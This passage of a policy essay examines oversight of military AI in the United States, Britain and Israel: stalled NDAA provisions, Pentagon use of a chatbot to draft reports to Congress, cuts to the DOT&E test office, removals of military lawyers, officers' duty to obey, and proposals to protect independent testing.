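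Neither version appears to have become law as of early December 2026. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. Democrats objected to the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. The House also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. In the Senate, the vote on a motion to take up the committee's bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and the motion was no longer pending by July 23.

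Democrats wrote most of the AI rules and then held up the bill that contained them. A senator can support one section and oppose the war that the rest of the bill would fund. Such disputes can delay the AI rules, which is a drawback of making AI policy in a law that covers everything from warships to combat boots. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the NDAA one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy, largely because Congress nearly always passes it eventually.

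POGO reported in September that negotiators from the two chambers could still work from the committee's text without a Senate vote on it. In late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include strong AI rules. If the chambers don't agree on a bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both versions expire and the next Congress has to start again.

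The previous year's act, already in force, ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and to set up a committee of senior officials on the risks of more advanced AI. Members of Congress can ask for the results of both without passing a new law.

### Reports that AI writes

Congress gets many of its facts from reports that it requires by law. GAO counted about 500 such requirements for the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. In June 2026 Emil Michael said at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that AI could cut the staff time for drafting such a report from 200 hours to five. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports the speech and an earlier example from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary. Glassman had told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house chatbot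 service. A week later the team called the result the best report it had written in five years.

Michael has reason to be impatient with reports to Congress. He finds them repetitive and thinks only a handful of people read them, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). The Senate committee seems to agree in part, because its bill would repeal some existing reporting requirements. A clear AI draft may also be better than a dull one by an exhausted official.

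But neither example shows that the reports were accurate. Michael's figures were a rough illustration, and Glassman, who didn't name the report, was repeating a team's opinion of its own work. Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* found it unclear how the department checks AI drafts before sending them. The department didn't respond when Fortune asked for comment.

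The obvious danger is that an AI draft will contain invented facts. If a draft makes 200 factual statements and 1 percent are wrong, it contains two errors, and a reader can't tell which two. Officials also make mistakes, so a fair test would compare AI drafts with older reports on the same subjects. GAO could check a sample of each against the original records.

Even a draft with no errors could leave Congress worse off, because the system Michael described, loaded with "all the papers," can summarize only what the department has already written down. Suppose Congress asks how often the colonel's software raises false alerts. An official who spends 200 hours on the answer may discover that nobody has measured it, and may have to phone the unit and ask why. An AI system working from the program's papers could instead produce a fluent page about the 94 percent. Using it would save some wasted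 effort, but could also remove the only occasion on which anyone in the Pentagon looks into the question.

The saving is also modest for a department of about 3.5 million people. If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, writing them would occupy about 135 people full time. Congress could accept AI drafts and still insist that a named official verify every figure and attach the data behind it. Aides could then spend their time examining the data. Without such a rule, an aide might well ask another chatbot to summarize the report, and nobody in the department or Congress would have checked its claims.

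The practice is likely to spread. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week in September, up from 1.5 million in June (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

### Britain

Britain's Parliament has less direct power over weapons than Congress does. It rarely changes the details of the defense budget, and the government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons. Its committees mostly rely on questions, publicity and the government's habit of replying to their reports. But Parliament has its own small science office, which has advised members since 1989, while Congress gave up its equivalent.

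In 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, set up a special committee on AI in weapon systems. Its members included a former defense secretary, Lord Browne, and a former head of the armed forces, Lord Houghton, so it was harder to put off with evasive answers than most committees. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, said that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep humans in control throughout a weapon's life, and give Parliament enough information to hold ministers to account.

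The government replied in early 2024. It repeated that humans would keep control of Britain's nuclear weapons, but it declined to adopt a definition. The Ministry of Defence had argued that a narrow one would soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. Definitions do become outdated, but without one, no committee can check a minister's promise that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

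That November the ministry published detailed rules, known as JSP 936, on making AI dependable. They make a senior person in each part of the ministry responsible for AI, and they set who must approve a project by how serious its ethical risks are. This was progress, and the Lords' inquiry may have helped, although the ministry had begun work on its AI policy before the committee existed. The rules are internal instructions, so the ministry can change them without a vote. In January 2025 a Commons defence subcommittee found a different weakness, a gap between the ministry's enthusiasm for AI and its progress in building skills.

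### Israel

In Israel, much of the expertise is inside military intelligence. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, recruits some of the country's best young programmers and calls them back as reservists after they join technology companies. Yossi Sariel, one of its commanders, was also one of the country's leading advocates of military AI. In 2021 he published a book under his initials about combining human and machine judgment to find targets.

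Reserve service spreads technical knowledge through society more widely in Israel than it does in the United States or Britain. A member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, could easily find a civilian engineer who understands targeting software. But that engineer may have helped build it, may expect to serve with the same unit again, and can't legally discuss classified information.

The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee oversees the army mostly behind closed doors, and its intelligence subcommittee is even more secretive. Members may have questioned officers closely about Lavender, the program that recommended targets in Gaza, but outsiders wouldn't know. The State Comptroller, whom the Knesset elects, can audit the army as well as civilian ministries. In 2024 the comptroller criticized the government's slow progress on a national AI program, which is largely civilian.

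As of early December 2026, neither the Knesset nor the comptroller appears to have published a review of AI-assisted targeting. The comptroller could, however, ask the army for any records of how long officers spent on each target.

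## What happens when civilian leaders themselves press for speed?

Much of the pressure for speed at the Pentagon now comes from the top civilian, Secretary Hegseth. His AI strategy of January 2026 accepts more risk in return for faster adoption, and he has also shrunk DOT&E, the office that would measure some of that risk. Most writing on civilian control instead assumes that the officer is in a hurry and the civilian asks for records of how long officers spent on each target. Those records exist only if someone in charge made units keep them.

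Suppose the colonel has learned that only one alert in seven is correct at the front and now wants six more months of trials, but the secretary wants the software in the field this quarter. It is then no longer obvious what civilian control requires.

### Two readings

When civilian leaders press for speed, civilian control may be working as it should. Voters elected a president, the president appointed a secretary, and the secretary has accepted a risk. Civilian leaders' right to be wrong includes being too hasty as well as too cautious. In *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, Schake (2025) proposes two tests of whether relations are healthy: whether the president can fire anybody, and whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. By those tests, the danger is a colonel who delays the software because the secretary seems reckless.

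The other reading is that civilian control doesn't belong to the secretary alone. Thirteen former defense secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs wrote in *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022) that all three branches of government share it. Most military facilities display photographs of the chain of command, with the president at the top. Feaver and Kohn, in the article that the National Defense University gives to senior officers, suggest adding one of the Capitol dome as a reminder that control is shared. A secretary who weakens testing deprives Congress and the next secretary of what the tests would have shown.

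The law on DOT&E gives some support to both readings. The U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the director to answer requests for information from any committee of Congress, so the office doesn't exist for the secretary alone. It also entitles the director to "sufficient professional staff" but gives no number, which lets the secretary argue that 30 people are enough.

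Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, called the cuts to the Pentagon's test office "surprising". Capaccio reports in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that in early 2026 House and Senate negotiators proposed $336 million for testing, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. The negotiators also criticized the cuts, but in a statement that wasn't legally binding. Hegseth's defenders can fairly say that if Congress thinks the office is too small, it can set the office's size in law.

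An October 2025 memo affects Congress more directly. In it, Hegseth and his deputy told nearly everyone in the department to clear any official contact with Congress through one legislative affairs office, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clamps down on military interactions with Congress*. The services and commands had previously managed their own contacts. The memo exempts the inspector general and preserves whistleblowers' rights, and a spokesman said it wouldn't change how or from whom Congress receives information. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat, replied that Congress decides whom it will talk to.

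Having a single office stop the Army and the Navy from giving Congress contradictory figures is convenient, but it can also hide useful disagreement. During the missile gap debate, the Army's and Navy's lower estimates were a sign that the Air Force's might be wrong.

Testing can also settle some disputes between a bold secretary and a cautious Congress. Suppose the secretary would field any system with at least a 40 percent chance of being ready, while Congress wants at least 70 percent. If the current estimate is 50 percent, they disagree, and the outcome depends on who has more power. Now suppose they order a test that would raise the estimate to about 82 percent if the system passes and lower it to about 11 percent if it fails. Both would then field the system if it passed and hold it back if it failed, even though they still disagree about how much risk to accept.

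The test takes time, and the secretary objects to the delay. That is reason enough to skip a test of one urgently needed system, but a weaker reason to shrink the office that tests all of them, because more disputes will then stay at 50 percent.

The first reading seems right about decisions, since a secretary who has seen the colonel's figures and fields the software anyway is using an authority that no colonel or tester has. The second seems right about knowledge. Brooks says political leaders are themselves obliged to maintain the capacity for oversight and to make clear that they want to hear advice against their preferences. One way to judge a particular decision is to ask whether Congress or the next secretary could still discover that it was a mistake. They probably could if the secretary fielded the software and made units keep logs, but not if nobody remained to examine them. Some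 of this damage is reversible, since DOT&E had regained 15 of its civilian posts by January 2026, but new staff can't observe trials that the Army has already run without them.

### What the colonel may do

The colonel's first duty is to advise. Feaver and Kohn call this "speaking up, not speaking out", which means telling superiors what they need to hear, in private and before the decision, without going to the press. The colonel should give the secretary the false-alert figure and some options that save time, such as sending the software to only one brigade or forbidding its use near farms. A secretary in a hurry is more likely to accept one of those than a flat no.

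The colonel should also put the objection in writing. The law requires the Army to send DOT&E the results of all its operational tests promptly, and DOT&E's annual report to Congress must assess waivers of testing requirements. So if the secretary cuts the trials short, Congress should learn about it without the colonel bypassing any superiors, provided DOT&E still has staff to read what the Army sends.

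Congress can ask officers to testify, and top officers promise under oath before Senate confirmation to give it their personal professional opinion if asked. Congress can't make them reveal what they told the president, and Feaver and Kohn warn that the White House may treat candor as insubordination. A colonel speaking officially would also need clearance under the October 2025 memo. A senator would probably do better to call a general who has made the promise and ask what share of alerts would be correct at the front, because it is too easy to answer yes when asked whether the system is ready.

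Resignation is more controversial. Schake thinks an officer who receives a lawful order can only obey it or resign. Feaver and Kohn oppose resignation in protest by the top two dozen or so officers, because presidents would start choosing generals unlikely to cause trouble. A colonel's resignation wouldn't cause a political crisis, but the program would lose the person who knows about the false alerts.

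The colonel could also accept the order but delay carrying it out, by scheduling extra trials and falsely citing bad weather. This might save lives, but it is shirking in Feaver's sense. It is also worse than objecting openly, because the secretary can't respond to an objection that the colonel hides.

### The military's lawyers

An officer who suspects that an order is illegal can ask a judge advocate (JAG), a lawyer in uniform. The armed forces have about 5,000 judge advocates on active duty. They are supposed to separate what the law requires from what is merely prudent. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) sums up their relationship with commanders as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". The Pentagon's law-of-war program also requires a legal review of new weapons.

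Using an unready system is usually unwise but legal. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, so a commander who knows that six in seven alerts are false would probably break it by ordering troops to shoot at every alert. Ordering a gunner to use the same software as an aid would probably be lawful if the gunner has time to check each alert. Poor testing also leads to poor legal advice, because a lawyer who doesn't know the false-alert rate can't tell how close the Army is to breaking the law.

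In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) counts three removals, but the Navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* Hegseth said he wanted "sound constitutional advice" and no "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He also planned to lower the posts from three stars to two. The posts had gained the third star after scandals over the treatment of detainees, because lawyers' warnings hadn't reached the highest levels of government.

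Hegseth had the authority to do this, and his complaint wasn't new. Charles Pede, a former top Army lawyer, warned in 2021 that commanders and lawyers had grown used to counterterrorism rules much stricter than the law of war. A lawyer who presents these stricter rules as law is making a decision that belongs to civilians or commanders. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy top lawyer of the Air Force, accepted that an administration may choose leaders who will carry out its lawful policies. But he pointed out that civilian and military leaders set the rules for using force and lawyers only advise on them, and he said the loss of a star sent a "disastrous" message.

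Federal law bars defense officials from interfering with these lawyers' independent advice, under *10 U.S.C. § 7037* for the Army and similar laws for the other services. These laws don't protect the lawyers' jobs, so a lawyer who has watched a predecessor lose the post may soften an opinion even if no one interferes.

The removals probably had a limited effect on the battlefield, because the top lawyers advise the services' leaders on matters such as equipping the forces, not commanders in combat. They are therefore more likely to see a dispute over buying the colonel's software than one over a particular shot. In *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, Maurer (2025) also argues that institutional obstacles keep lawyers in tactical units from being a safeguard against misuse of the military.

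Congress responded in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. According to House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025), the act requires the secretary to tell Congress why a service's top lawyer was removed. The compromise text set a deadline of five days after the removal. A former military lawyer told Defense One that the reasons might be generic, and the services often say only that they have lost "trust and confidence" in an officer.

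### Should officers ever refuse a lawful order?

Graham Parsons, who resigned from teaching at West Point in 2025, argues that officers may have an ethical duty to resist some extraordinary orders that aren't clearly illegal. Schake replies that almost nobody in the military is qualified to judge which lawful orders corrode democracy, and that courts and legislatures should make such orders unlawful. According to another reply in Lawfare, even trained lawyers often disagree about what the Constitution requires.

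Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, takes a middle position after six months of observation at a military college. Army doctrine tells officers to reject orders that are "illegal, unethical or immoral". Braver would narrow this to "illegal or manifestly unethical" orders and have officers report their refusal at once and risk punishment. Feaver and Kohn answer that military law does not allow officers to disobey a legal order on moral grounds. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis*, wants Congress to create limited legal protection for senior commanders who defy certain orders to use force at home.

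These scholars mostly have in mind orders that threaten civil liberties or democracy. The colonel's case for refusal is much weaker. An article in War on the Rocks separates objections that an order is immoral or politically harmful from objections that it would defeat the mission, and the colonel's is mainly about the mission. Competent officers can disagree about whether software is good enough. Braver's word "manifestly" would also exclude most such cases, since it takes a careful trial to discover that six alerts in seven are false. If soldiers were already shooting farmers because of the software, and the secretary ordered them to carry on without checking, the order would be manifestly wrong and probably illegal.

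### Making a check harder to disable

If officers should nearly always obey, Congress has to protect the supply of information in some other way. DOT&E already has weak versions of several protections:

| Protection | What DOT&E has now | What a stronger version could prevent | How leaders could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | None | A new director with every administration | Keep the director and cut the staff |
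| Limits on removal | The president may remove the director but must give Congress the reasons | Dismissal over an unwelcome report | Challenge the limit in court |
| Separate budget | The president's budget must show DOT&E's funding separately | Cuts hidden in a larger total | Leave posts empty despite the money |
| Direct reporting | The director reports to the secretary and Congress | Other officials editing bad news | Leave the office too small to find much |
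| Minimum staffing | "Sufficient" staff, with no number | Cuts like those of May 2025 | Hire people without the right skills |

The best way to protect independent oversight depends on how leaders are likely to weaken it. Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff and contractors, so a fixed term for the director wouldn't have helped. Limits on removal look especially doubtful since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies. GAO is safer because it works for Congress, and its head's 15-year term outlasts any president. Congress could require DOT&E to give GAO a copy of its raw test data, so that no secretary could cut off access to all of it, but a second copy would also make the data easier for spies to steal.

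A staffing minimum would address the 2025 cuts, but a fixed number would soon be out of date, so Congress could use a ratio instead. DOT&E had about one civilian post for every three programs before the cuts, and at that rate its 173 programs would need about 58 posts rather than 45. Overseeing fewer programs would be an easy way to get around the ratio, so Congress would also have to specify which ones count. It would need a separate rule for contractors.

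It might work better to change a hurried secretary's incentives. Suppose the law barred the Army from giving targeting software to more than one brigade until DOT&E had reported on it. A secretary who cut the test office would then slow down their own program. Testers would face pressure to write quick, shallow reports, and the law would need an exception for emergencies, preferably one that expired after a few months. Still, the secretary would have a reason to keep the office well staffed.

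The bills for fiscal year 2027 rely more on explanations. Both chambers' versions would require the secretary to notify Congress within five days when certain generals and admirals leave their posts early, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate version would also require a fuller report within 30 days. The officer would already be gone by then, but Congress could see a pattern in a series of weak explanations.

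The main objection to these protections is that testers whom nobody can remove are hard to hold accountable. A director with a guaranteed job and budget could keep asking for one more trial, since people are more likely to blame a tester for a missed fault than for a delay. Soldiers might die waiting for the system, and voters couldn't punish anyone for it. Feaver and Kohn's case against giving officers a private veto applies equally to testers.

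That is a strong argument against letting testers decide what the Army buys, but a much weaker one against letting them look at the data and report what they find. DOT&E mostly reviews data and reports, but a stubborn director could hold up a weapon indefinitely by refusing to approve its test plan. Congress could set a deadline for that approval, after which the secretary could overrule the director in writing and send Congress a copy. The director must already ask the services for comments on the annual report and print any that arrive on time. GAO could also check the testers' record by counting how many of the faults they predicted later appeared in use and how many they missed.
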